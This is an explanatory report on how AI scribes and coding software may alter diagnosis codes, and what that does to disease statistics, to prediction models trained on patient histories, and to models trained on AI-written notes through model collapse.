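Insurers have mostly responded by paying less. *Policy brief* reports that since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many level-four and level-five claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reported that by April 2026, insurers were also using algorithms to find unusually high levels and comparing doctors with colleagues who had similar patients. Several insurers had paused, delayed or dropped such policies after objections from doctors and state regulators.

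The Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers say they are using data to identify upcoding and are setting expectations for hospitals that use AI, according to ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*. The American Hospital Association complains that some insurers lower a coded level without reading the note, so hospitals have to appeal to be paid in full. It has asked Congress and the administration to stop this practice. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict insurers' use of AI to lower codes.

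Federal and state authorities have also pursued insurers over their own coding. In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle federal allegations, and in May Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare. The hospital association presents these cases as proof of hypocrisy. The cases are a fair reason to be sceptical of the insurers' studies, but they don't show that hospitals' codes are accurate.

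Participants at the Peterson institute's workshop suggested requiring providers to disclose when AI helps to produce a code, and monitoring for sudden rises in coding. They generally favoured lowering prices for services where coding intensity had increased. Lower prices could control spending without anyone checking which codes were accurate, so they would do little for researchers who use the codes.

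Automatic reductions could make the data worse. If an insurer lowers a claim from level four to level three and stores only the level it paid, its database will not match the clinic's record of the same visit. Blanket reductions also affect doctors who never used a scribe and whose coding never changed. The Peterson institute expects these doctors to be disproportionately small, rural and independent providers, and the reductions would give them a financial reason to adopt the same software.

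## How would changed coding distort disease statistics?

When disease rates are calculated from coded records, a disease can seem to become rarer because doctors have stopped coding it, or more common because software codes it more often. No published study has shown an AI scribe distorting a disease rate in this way, but several earlier changes in recording have had this effect.

### From true cases to coded cases

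Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a code identifies a disease. Sensitivity (Se), which is the same as coding completeness, is the share of people with the disease who have the code, so it falls when codes are lost. Specificity (Sp) is the share of people without the disease who don't have the code, so it falls when false codes are added.

Let p be the true prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. A fraction Se of them have the code, which adds Se × p to the count. Of the remaining 1 − p, a fraction 1 − Sp have the code by mistake. The database therefore shows:

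observed prevalence = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

In the hypothetical database below, 10,000 of 100,000 patients have the disease, so p is 10% in every row.

| Situation | Se | Sp | True cases with a code | False codes | Observed prevalence | Share of coded patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before scribes | 0.80 | 0.995 | 8,000 | 450 | 8.45% | 95% |
| Scribes lose codes | 0.64 | 0.995 | 6,400 | 450 | 6.85% | 93% |
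| AI adds codes | 0.90 | 0.985 | 9,000 | 1,350 | 10.35% | 87% |

Losing one code in five makes the disease appear to fall by 19%, and adding codes makes it appear to rise by 22%. The items that the Dutch study called symptoms and measurements also fell by a fifth, but nobody has shown that codes fell as much.

The 10.35% figure is the closest to the truth, but only because 1,350 false codes roughly offset 1,000 missing ones. A researcher who compared it with the previous year's 8.45% would still report an increase that did not occur.

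The extra codes also change who is counted as having the disease. If 20% of people with the disease develop a complication within ten years, compared with 2% of people without it, the complication rate among coded patients would drop from 19.0% to 17.7%, as if treatment had improved.

False codes distort prevalence more for rare diseases, because more patients lack the disease and could wrongly receive its code. If only 1% of patients had the disease, the same added codes would raise observed prevalence from 1.30% to 2.39%, an increase of 84%. Codes for rare diseases are probably more specific than this example assumes, so the real distortion would be smaller.

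The prevalence of a lifelong illness would respond slowly, because old codes stay in the record. If one in 15 people with the disease had been diagnosed in the past year, and scribes affected only those people's codes, observed prevalence would fall from 8.45% to 8.34%, but the number of true new cases with a code would fall by a fifth. Incidence, the rate of new cases, is therefore a better place to look first for an effect.

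### Anxiety and depression in Wales

Data from Wales show how far a coded rate can differ from a survey rate. *Case-finding for common mental disorders of anxiety and depression in primary care* linked GP records to a mental health questionnaire that residents of Caerphilly answered in 2001 and again in 2008. The share whose answers indicated anxiety or depression barely changed, from 32% to 33%. The same search of their GP records identified 7.4% of respondents in the first round and 12.6% in the second, so a researcher with only those records would have seen a 70% increase. The search's specificity stayed at 0.96, but its sensitivity rose from 0.15 to 0.29.

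Changed coding habits may not explain all of this. The search counted old diagnoses if the patient was still having treatment, and by 2008 there were more years of records to search. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard, because it measures how people feel when they answer it. In the second round, the search found 36 people whose answers didn't indicate anxiety or depression, but 35 of them were taking medication for it, and some may have been getting better.

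The choice of code list could also affect whether a study found an increase. Across more than 500,000 Welsh patients, GPs recorded 20.3 new diagnoses of anxiety or depression per 1,000 person-years in 2000 and 20.0 in 2009. (A person-year is one person followed for one year.) The rate of new symptom codes rose from 6.5 to 20.7. A study would have reported a 43% rise between those two years if it counted both diagnoses and symptoms, but almost no change if it counted only diagnoses.

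Records from 361 UK practices show a similar shift. Walters, Rait and colleagues (2012), in *Recent Trends in the Incidence of Anxiety Diagnoses and Symptoms*, found that new anxiety diagnoses fell from 7.9 to 4.9 per 1,000 person-years between 1998 and 2008, while newly coded anxiety symptoms rose from 3.9 to 5.8.

The cause of the shift is much harder to identify. Archer and colleagues list several possible causes, including payment rules for depression introduced in 2006, a new talking therapy service and the 2008 recession. *Recent trends in primary-care antidepressant prescribing to children and young people* compared quarterly rates in the two years before the payment rules with those in the two years after. It found no statistically significant change, even though codes for depressive symptoms more than doubled between 2003 and 2013.

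### A payment scheme, a new code system and a pandemic

The Quality and Outcomes Framework began paying British practices for the care of listed conditions in April 2004. From April 2006, it also required GPs to specify whether a patient's diabetes was type 1 or type 2. In *Clinical code usage in UK general practice*, Zghebi, Reeves and colleagues (2022) suggest this may have led practices to record more cases.

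Whether diabetes appears to be becoming more common depends on how researchers count it. Tate, Dungey and colleagues (2017), in *Quality of recording of diabetes in the UK*, examined records from 684 practices between 1995 and 2014. Incidence did not appear to have risen since 2004 when they counted only diagnosis codes, but the number of new cases kept rising until 2012 when they added codes that merely suggest diabetes. Excluding the practices they judged to have poor-quality coding, about 15% of the total, raised the estimated incidence and reduced an apparent fall in type 2 diabetes after 2009.

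Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by leaving out the affected years. *Inequalities in the prevalence recording of 205 chronic conditions* used diagnoses from April 2006 onwards because the scheme's launch two years earlier had changed how practices recorded them.

The clearest break in disease statistics came in October 2015, when the United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,600 to 71,500. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, analysed insurance claims covering at least 18 million people in each month from 2010 to 2017. They grouped the codes into broader categories using three different systems. In two of these systems, the recorded prevalence of about 16% of categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch.

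In the system that adjusts payments to health plans in the federal insurance marketplaces, recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% and diabetes with chronic complications by 92.4%. Heart attacks rose largely because the system's heart attack category began to include a common type it had previously left out. Another system already included that type, and its heart attack rate didn't change meaningfully. For diabetes, ICD-10 had introduced single codes for combinations such as diabetes with low blood sugar, which doctors had previously recorded as two conditions. The third system uses very broad categories, such as all diseases of the circulation, and none changed by as much as 20%.

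Ellis and colleagues could see these jumps because almost everyone switched at once, with 99.8% of diagnoses already using the new codes in October 2015. AI scribes spread more gradually. In the Spanish hospital network that Alcázar-Peral and colleagues studied, the share of outpatient consultations with a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% over 16 months. If a scribe cut sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.64 wherever doctors used it, and each patient's code depended on one consultation, observed prevalence in the example above would drift from 8.41% to 7.95%, which would look like a slow decline in the disease itself.

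The pandemic makes it harder to choose a baseline. Beaney and colleagues found that English practices entered 21% fewer codes in the second year after diagnosis for conditions diagnosed in 2019 than for those diagnosed in 2015. Patients probably saw their GPs less, and nothing suggests that their illnesses had gone away. A study that used 2020 as its "before" year could therefore mistake a return to normal coding for an effect of an AI scribe.

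### When only some practices change

If every practice changed in the same way, trends would be wrong but comparisons between places would mostly remain valid. For example, if the disease affects 12% of people in one town and 10% in another, the database shows 10.04% and 8.45% at the original sensitivity of 0.80. If both towns adopt a scribe that lowers sensitivity to 0.64, it shows 8.12% and 6.85%, and the first town still appears to have 19% more disease. If only the first town adopts it, the figures are 8.12% and 8.45%, so the town with more disease appears to have less.

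Differential recording means a true case is more likely to get a code in one group than in another. Scribe use already differs between groups that researchers compare. In the August 2025 survey in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 5% of GPs at practices with up to 5,000 patients used a scribe, compared with 17% at practices with more than 12,500. Among locums, who fill in temporarily, 5% used one, compared with 18% of GP partners.

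Use of AI also varies among American hospitals, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). In the paper's 2025 survey, 73% of hospitals used AI to document consultations and 45% used it to generate or suggest billing codes. At least 28% therefore used AI for documentation but not for coding, so some hospitals could be losing codes while others were adding them. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that generative AI was 20 percentage points more common in hospitals with Epic's record system and 5.5 points less common in the most deprived fifth of areas. Differences in recorded disease between rich and poor areas could therefore partly reflect which hospitals used AI.

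Language may matter as well. In the UK survey, 38% of scribe users reported more errors when several people were in the room, and 31% when the patient's first language wasn't English. The Dutch GPs in the study by van Linschoten and colleagues noticed poorer summaries when patients switched between languages. In simulated English and Spanish consultations, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes. These findings concern the text of the notes, and none of the studies measured coding completeness by language. *Beyond Time Saved* points out that most evaluations of scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

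Doctors use scribes selectively, even within one department. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford, where doctors decided visit by visit whether to use a scribe and did so 18.2% of the time. Patients in scribed visits were younger (median age 38, compared with 41), and a smaller share were in the second most urgent category (6.3%, compared with 10.9%). A simple comparison would probably find fewer serious diagnoses in the scribed visits even if the software had no effect on coding.

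### Gaps that don't look like gaps

Multiple imputation, a standard way to handle incomplete data, fills each blank several times with plausible values based on what the record shows about similar patients. In its usual form, it assumes that data are missing at random. This means that the chance of a blank can depend on information in the record but, once the analyst has accounted for that information, doesn't depend on the missing value.

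Dixon and Seeley object that the assumption often fails because social circumstances shape what GPs record. AI scribes could make this worse because many records don't show whether one wrote the note, which leaves analysts unable to account for it. Whether a value is missing may also depend on the value itself. A GP who pastes in notes might still type a high blood pressure of 190 into its field but leave a normal 128 in the note's text. Software that estimated the missing values from the recorded readings would then make the practice's patients look less healthy than they are. The same problem arises when GPs deliberately leave out a diagnosis because recording it might harm the patient.

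A missing diagnosis code is even harder to deal with, because no empty field shows that it is missing. *Population trends in the 10-year incidence and prevalence of diabetic retinopathy* lacked ethnicity data for 30% of patients with diabetes, but the researchers could see which patients those were. They couldn't see which patients were missing a code for retinopathy, an eye disease that diabetes causes. The paper acknowledges that a patient without the code may not have the disease, or that their status may be unknown.

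### How to detect a change

To detect an effect, researchers first need a record of whether the clinician used a scribe in each consultation. Preiksaitis and colleagues used the record system's data on how each note was written, and counted any visit whose note contained AI-generated characters as a scribe visit. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* relied on notes that mentioned the patient's consent to the scribe. That method would miss many British consultations, since only 63% of scribe users in the UK survey routinely asked for consent.

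With a flag and a start date for each practice, researchers can use a staggered roll-out to compare practices that have a scribe with those still waiting for one. Suppose new diabetes codes fall from 6.0 to 5.0 per 1,000 patients in practices that have just received a scribe, and from 6.0 to 5.8 in those still waiting. The fall of 0.2 in the waiting practices is an estimate of what would have happened without the scribe, so the scribe's estimated effect is a loss of 0.8 per 1,000. A new guideline or a bad winter would affect both groups, so its effect should cancel out. The method assumes that coding in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier years.

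Holmgren and colleagues used this kind of design to study billing. They grouped visits by access to a scribe, which avoids bias from doctors choosing which patients to use it with but dilutes the effect. In the first phase of the Wisconsin project described in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the median clinician used the scribe in about 65% of visits, so an analysis by access would show roughly two thirds of the scribe's effect on a visit where it was used. Assigning start dates at random would be better still, because practices that volunteer early may already code differently.

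Researchers can also check outcomes that a scribe shouldn't affect. Preiksaitis and colleagues compared the time doctors spent on tasks such as entering orders, reasoning that a large difference would mean the patients seen with a scribe were easier to treat. They found little difference. Laboratory results could serve the same purpose in a study of coding. If diabetes codes fall in practices with scribes but the number of raised HbA1c results doesn't, the coding has probably changed. If both fall, the practices may be seeing fewer people with diabetes or testing fewer of them.

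The Stanford team also shuffled the scribe labels among each doctor's visits 200 times, and the apparent time saving vanished. But shuffling also breaks any link between scribes and easier patients, so this test can't rule out such a link in the real data.

Researchers can also use laboratory results to measure completeness directly. They could find every patient with two HbA1c results of 48 or more and count how many receive a diabetes code within three months, with and without a scribe. The questionnaire in the Massachusetts depression study offers a similar check.

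Prescriptions can reveal other missing cases. In the second round of the Welsh study, the search missed 280 people whose answers indicated anxiety or depression, and 76 of them were taking a relevant medicine without any diagnosis code. A second set of records can also reveal missing cases. *Algorithms for the Capture and Adjudication of Prevalent and Incident Diabetes* reports that diabetes incidence over eight years was 4% in GP records from CPRD, 2.5% in hospital records and 5% in the two combined. Hospital records will be a weaker check if hospitals adopt scribes with the same faults. For fatigue or period pain, there may be no other coded evidence.

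### Correcting the figures

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity of a code, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true prevalence:

p = (observed prevalence + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With an observed prevalence of 6.85%, a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.995, this correction gives the correct prevalence of 10%. A researcher who still used the old sensitivity of 0.80 would get 8.0%, so a false decline would remain after the correction.

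Researchers therefore need to validate the code list again once some practices start using scribes, separately for practices with and without them. Reviewers would take a random sample of patients with a code on the list and another of patients without one, and establish who has the disease. Like billing auditors, they would need evidence other than the scribe's note, such as test results or interviews with patients.

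False codes are fairly easy to find this way. In the example, about 473 of 500 coded patients would have the disease before scribes, and about 435 after AI added codes. Missed cases take more work because, when scribes lose codes in the example, only about one in 26 uncoded patients has the disease, so reviewers would have to check many people without it. They could save effort by sampling more heavily from patients whose test results or prescriptions suggest the disease, then weighting the findings to represent everyone.

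It isn't clear how often researchers would have to repeat this validation. Zghebi and colleagues compared the codes that practices used for 18 conditions between 2000 and 2013, and concluded that a code list for severe mental illness can last five years but one for diabetes or cancer only two. Those estimates reflect how quickly people changed their choice of codes, whereas a software update could change the coding overnight at every practice that uses the product. It would therefore make sense to repeat the validation after any major update.

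Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. It doesn't show which 1,350 people have false codes or which 1,000 have missing codes, so a study that follows individual patients would still include some of the wrong people.

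## What would changed codes do to models trained on patient histories?

Correcting a disease rate doesn't help a model that learns from individual histories. Such a model learns to predict what doctors will code, which isn't quite the same as predicting illness. If AI scribes changed the codes, its predictions could change even if patients' health didn't. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for scribes, but research on existing models shows how it could happen.

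### How codes become predictions

These models are based on the design of the language models behind chatbots. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. A patient-history model treats each coded event as a token, so it would process the invented patient's diabetes code but not the sentence "This is type 2 diabetes".

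*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large research study. The model covers 1,256 diagnoses at the level of ICD-10 codes such as E11. It uses each person's first recorded diagnosis of each disease and their age at the time, along with their sex, weight category, smoking and drinking, to predict the next diagnosis and how soon it will come. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that such models could help to choose people for screening, though they note that regulation of these uses is still at an early stage.

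Epic, the American records company, has built a much larger model, first called Comet and now Curiosity. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients, including laboratory results, prescriptions and procedures as well as diagnoses. It simulates many possible futures for a patient and counts how many include a given event. If six of 60 include a stroke, it puts the risk at 10%. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models built specifically for them.

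Curiosity is close to routine use. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reported in August that 20 healthcare organisations were validating it and that Epic planned to build it into its record software in March 2027.

Researchers in London were training England's equivalent, a model called Foresight, on de-identified NHS data from about 57 million people. In June 2025, NHS England paused the project after a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it hadn't known that GP data collected for COVID-19 research were being used this way, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still describes it as "currently paused". Richard Dobson, one of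 the lead researchers, called the pilot's data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), and hoped to add clinicians' notes and blood tests later. Without them, the model has little other information to use if a diagnosis code is missing.

### Recording habits that look like biology

Delphi-2M is the clearest evidence that a model can learn patterns that come from how data were collected rather than from disease. It was trained on UK Biobank, which combines GP records, hospital records, disease and death registries, and volunteers' own reports, but not every source is available for every person and period. If someone's hospital records are missing, their data will lack most diagnoses that only hospitals make.

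The model learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Hospitals made 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital data as in people with none. Some of that difference must be real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of these associations are artefacts of incomplete data.

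A scribe could create a similar pattern. If practices using a certain product coded few symptoms and few diagnoses, a model could learn that patients without symptom codes usually don't get diagnosis codes later. It would then predict good health for patients whose doctors had simply stopped coding.

The model also learned a good deal about disease. When the researchers tested it, without retraining, on 1.93 million people in Danish registries, its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a person who develops the disease than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The small drop suggests that many of the patterns the model learned hold in another country. However, AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, and a model can rank them well while overstating or understating everyone's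 risk.

Epic's model also seems to have learned doctors' diagnostic habits. Waxler and colleagues tested it on patients who later received one of nine rheumatic diagnoses. At some point before the diagnosis, it gave most of them at least a 10% risk of osteoarthritis, whichever disease they were later diagnosed with. The researchers think this is partly because osteoarthritis is a common diagnosis for unexplained joint pain, and partly because early diagnoses are often wrong or imprecise. They couldn't tell whether the model's early warnings came before doctors suspected the disease or merely reflected tests that doctors had ordered because they already suspected it.

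### Missing codes in the training data

If a developer uses diagnosis codes to label which past patients developed diabetes, every patient whose diabetes wasn't coded is labelled as not having it, which is a false negative. Suppose 1,000 patients have similar histories and 100 of them develop diabetes. The table shows what a model would learn if coding completeness fell from 80% to 64%, assuming no one is coded as having diabetes by mistake.

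| | 80% of cases coded | 64% of cases coded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop diabetes | 100 | 100 |
| Cases labelled correctly | 80 | 64 |
| Cases labelled as "no diabetes" | 20 | 36 |
| Risk the model learns | 8.0% | 6.4% |

If a clinic offered a prevention programme to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 7%, these patients would qualify under the old model but not under the retrained one, even though their true risk would still be 10%.

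Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem. Developers usually test a model on records held back from training, and those records would be missing codes too. The model would predict 64 cases, the test records would show 64, and the model would look accurate. Its AUC might not change if the scribe lost the same share of codes for everyone. If the scribe lost more codes for patients who speak through an interpreter, the model could learn to predict a lower risk for them, provided their records distinguished them from other patients.

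Missing codes also affect the information a model has about a patient when it makes a prediction. Delphi-2M doesn't use blood tests or prescriptions, so without her diabetes code the invented patient would appear healthier in its input, unless a hospital record or her own report supplied the diagnosis. Curiosity's input would still include her HbA1c and metformin, which might provide much of the same information as the code.

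Developers can avoid some of these errors by using outcomes that don't depend on a diagnosis code. In some of their tests, Waxler and colleagues asked whether a patient's HbA1c would fall below 7% within two to four months of a change in treatment, a question that a laboratory result can answer. But they defined diseases largely by ICD-10 codes, and they acknowledge that these definitions don't always match what happened.

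### When coding changes after training

A model can also go wrong, even with good training data, if coding changes once it is in use. For example, on the figures from the cancer study by Price and colleagues, a model trained on GPs' codes would predict about 40 bladder cancers among 1,000 patients coded with visible blood in the urine. If software then coded every mention of the symptom, about 29 in 1,000 would have bladder cancer, and the model would overstate the risk by more than a third. Real models also use age and other illnesses, so the error could be larger or smaller. Retraining on the new codes would correct the average, but it couldn't recover what the code used to show about the GP's concern.

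Billing can change a code's meaning too. At the American hospitals where anaemia codes rose fastest among maternity patients, admissions with an anaemia code outnumbered those with a transfusion by five to one in spring 2022 and by ten to one by early 2025. A model trained on the earlier records would probably overestimate how serious a bleed the code now indicates.

Curiosity may face this problem soon. Waxler and colleagues report that its training data run from January 2012 to April 2025, so doctors probably typed most of the underlying notes. By the planned release in March 2027, many of the doctors who use it will have scribes. Some will have Epic's own, which Fierce Healthcare says is already in use in more than 70 specialties. Epic could train the released version on newer records, and it points out that its database is updated as care is delivered and so reflects changes in practice.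 But newer records would also reflect any codes that scribes had added or lost.

A model's design affects how well it handles changed codes. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these models have generally treated each diagnosis code as a separate symbol, with no built-in link between codes for forms of the same disease. If doctors switched from a general diabetes code to a more specific one, such a model would have to learn from patients' histories that the two are related. The paper found that building in the ICD hierarchy improved performance, including on data from a different source. This could help when software assigns a closely related code, but not when it leaves a diagnosis uncoded.

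Models have failed because the data changed. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Nestor and colleagues in which accuracy fell sharply on data from 2008, the year a Boston hospital replaced the record system in its intensive care units. Adam and colleagues avoided the drop by matching the old and new labels for each measurement. This is perhaps the closest precedent for a change in coding, although the researchers found the problem in stored data and not while doctors were relying on the model. It was also easier to repair than a missing diagnosis code would be, because a renamed blood pressure reading is still in the record.

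Changes in patients and their behaviour have also caused problems for predictive models. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts because the pattern of alerts had changed, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023). *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) describes a model that predicted flu from Google searches. It worked well at first, then overestimated flu as people's search habits changed.

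### Models that alter their own training data

If doctors have acted on the model's predictions, recent records partly reflect the model's own influence. This complicates the obvious remedy for outdated patterns, which is to retrain the model on those records.

Adam and colleagues simulated this with about 31,000 intensive care stays at the Boston hospital. Their model predicted which patients would die. When it wrongly predicted a death, they assumed that a doctor who trusted the prediction would give only palliative care and that the patient would then die. The false prediction therefore became a recorded death in the data used for the model's next update.

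In one version, Adam and colleagues set the model to raise false alarms for 20% of the patients who would survive. Over as many as 50 updates, the false alarm rate kept rising while the AUC stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. The rate rose more slowly if doctors sometimes ignored the model. They call this a worst-case analysis, and it does assume that doctors would abandon patients because of a model's prediction.

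*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) criticises that assumption and shows that a model can also damage its training data by making correct predictions that doctors act on. If it correctly warns that a patient may die and the doctors save her, her record shows dangerous test results followed by survival. A model retrained on many such records learns to underestimate the danger of those results. The record is accurate, but it doesn't show that the warning changed the outcome.

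They simulated three situations using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In the first two rows below, the model always catches 90% of deaths, and specificity is the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm.

| Situation | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death | 5% of correct warnings prevent the death | Specificity falls from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining |
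| Training a new model to predict death after a kidney injury model has been in use | 5% of correct kidney warnings prevent the injury, and 18 deaths linked to it | Specificity falls from 0.63 to 0.58 |
| Using both models at once | Doctors act on 75% of correct warnings, which makes some of the other model's predictions out of date | Share of predictions still valid and correct falls from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death |

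The most dramatic figure comes from the retraining example, where false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors, although only one correct warning in 20 saved a life. Across all rounds of retraining, specificity fell on average from 0.60 to 0.48. The final version of the study, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, gives losses of 9% to 39% for retraining, according to ACP Internist.

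Both studies used real patients' data but simulated the doctors' responses, so they show what could happen under stated assumptions. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* said that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in healthcare, though researchers had noted them in predictive policing. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) argues mathematically, without relying on either simulation, that a risk score which prompts treatment becomes one of the causes of the outcome, so a new score that replaces it will misestimate the risks.

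Vaid and colleagues think that models which identify an existing disease are immune to reversed labels, because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. Software that suggests codes could weaken that protection. If a model predicted diabetes, the software suggested the code and a hurried GP accepted it, the prediction would enter the record as a diagnosis and could become a label for the next model. This loop would be more direct than the one Adam and colleagues simulated, since the GP would only have to accept the code without checking it. The risk is hypothetical, and a GP who checked the HbA1c first would prevent it.

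Removing the affected records is difficult. Vaid and colleagues tried labeling for the model which patients' care had changed because of a prediction, and also tried leaving those patients out, but neither fully restored its performance. Adam and colleagues had more success by dropping every new patient the model had predicted would die, but this also discards most of the real deaths it should learn from. Vaid recommends that hospitals track everyone whose care a prediction has affected, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, says such models need regular maintenance but aren't inherently unreliable.

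A hospital that introduces a scribe and a predictive model at the same time would face conflicting advice on that maintenance. After the Boston hospital changed its record system, Nestor and colleagues got the best results by retraining on the past year's data alone, because the model adapted quickly. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, this was one of the worst approaches, because recent records contained the most errors caused by the model. The hospital would need to know whether the codes had changed because of the scribe, the model or the patients. It could find out more by regularly checking the codes of a random sample of patients and keeping that sample out of the training data.

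## What happens when models are trained on records that models wrote?

Developers can improve the language models behind AI scribes and coding software by training them on medical notes. Once AI scribes have written many of those notes, each new model learns partly from earlier models' output. The risk is model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained this way lose variety and accuracy. Rare conditions usually disappear from their output first, and neither hospital coders nor software can code a diagnosis that a note doesn't mention.

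Researchers have produced severe collapse in medical text, but in experiments that left out most of what would counteract it in a working clinic. Nobody appears to have observed such collapse in real health records.

### Two small calculations

Suppose a finding appears in one of every 1,000 notes and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If the model writes 1,000 notes, each has a 0.999 chance of omitting the finding, so the chance that they all omit it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If they all do, the next model trained only on these notes has no example of the finding and can't reproduce it.

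Each further round increases the risk that the finding disappears. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula for this risk. After five rounds, the chance that the finding has disappeared is about 73% if it started in one note per 1,000, and about 4% if it started in ten. Across many repetitions of the experiment, the average frequency of the rarer finding stays at one in 1,000, because in the runs where it survives it appears, on average, in nearly four notes per 1,000. A disease could therefore vanish from the synthetic notes or look almost four times as common as it is.

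Measurements can lose variety too. Suppose that a model represents patients' blood pressures as a bell curve. It draws n readings from the curve, and the next model fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those readings most probable. The new curve is slightly too narrow on average, because its centre is the mean of the sample, and the readings lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the size of the effect: one fit keeps on average (n − 1)/n of the variance, a standard measure of spread. After k rounds, the average share left is:

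(1 − 1/n)^k

After five rounds, this is 0.9^5, or 59%, for ten readings and 99.5% for 1,000 readings. Sampling error alone would therefore reduce variety very slowly in a database of millions of notes. Suresh and colleagues calculate that a bell curve takes roughly n rounds to lose its spread. Real language models can lose variety much faster, because they don't learn frequencies exactly and developers often set them to favour the most likely words.

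### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known with their Nature paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which rare events start to disappear, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They attribute collapse to the sampling error in the calculations above, models too simple to represent the data, and training methods that fit the data imperfectly.

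Researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then trained each later model on text that its predecessor had generated. They measured how badly each model predicted real text by its perplexity, where lower is better. The first model's perplexity was 34, which means it did about as well as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words at each step. Training on generated text raised the perplexity of later models by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time, later models became only slightly worse.

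Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments discard the old data in every round, whereas developers tend to keep adding to theirs. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error on test stories rose from round to round when each round's synthetic stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the synthetic stories were added to the original ones.

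Keeping the original data mattered more than having a lot of data. In a further test, the synthetic set grew as large as the accumulated one but contained no original stories, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. The error kept rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses, which is worrying for anyone interested in rare findings.

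Part of the later dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers and describes an image experiment in which the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the result as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

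The same difference explains much of the apparent conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which argues that mixing in real data doesn't generally solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Accumulating data can stop errors from growing without limit, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the resulting model can still be worse than one trained on real data alone.

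Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially that all earlier data is deleted. Schaeffer and Kazdan had worked on the case for accumulation, so they aren't neutral. But the group also considers the loss of rare cases a real threat, and in medicine that loss matters most. A model's average error can stay stable while its performance on uncommon diseases gets worse.

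By 2026 there was fairly broad agreement that training on model output doesn't lead to collapse by itself. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes the earlier research as finding that the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation, which means keeping all the old data while adding new data, prevents collapse under standard assumptions, but it also constructs artificial cases in which models that accumulate data still collapse very quickly.

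Most of these proofs assume that developers know which data are real. Turgeman and Tirer drop that assumption. In their set-up, each new batch mixes real and synthetic samples without labels, and the model fits a bell curve to everything collected so far. The curve approaches the true one if the following product, added up over all rounds, grows without limit:

(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

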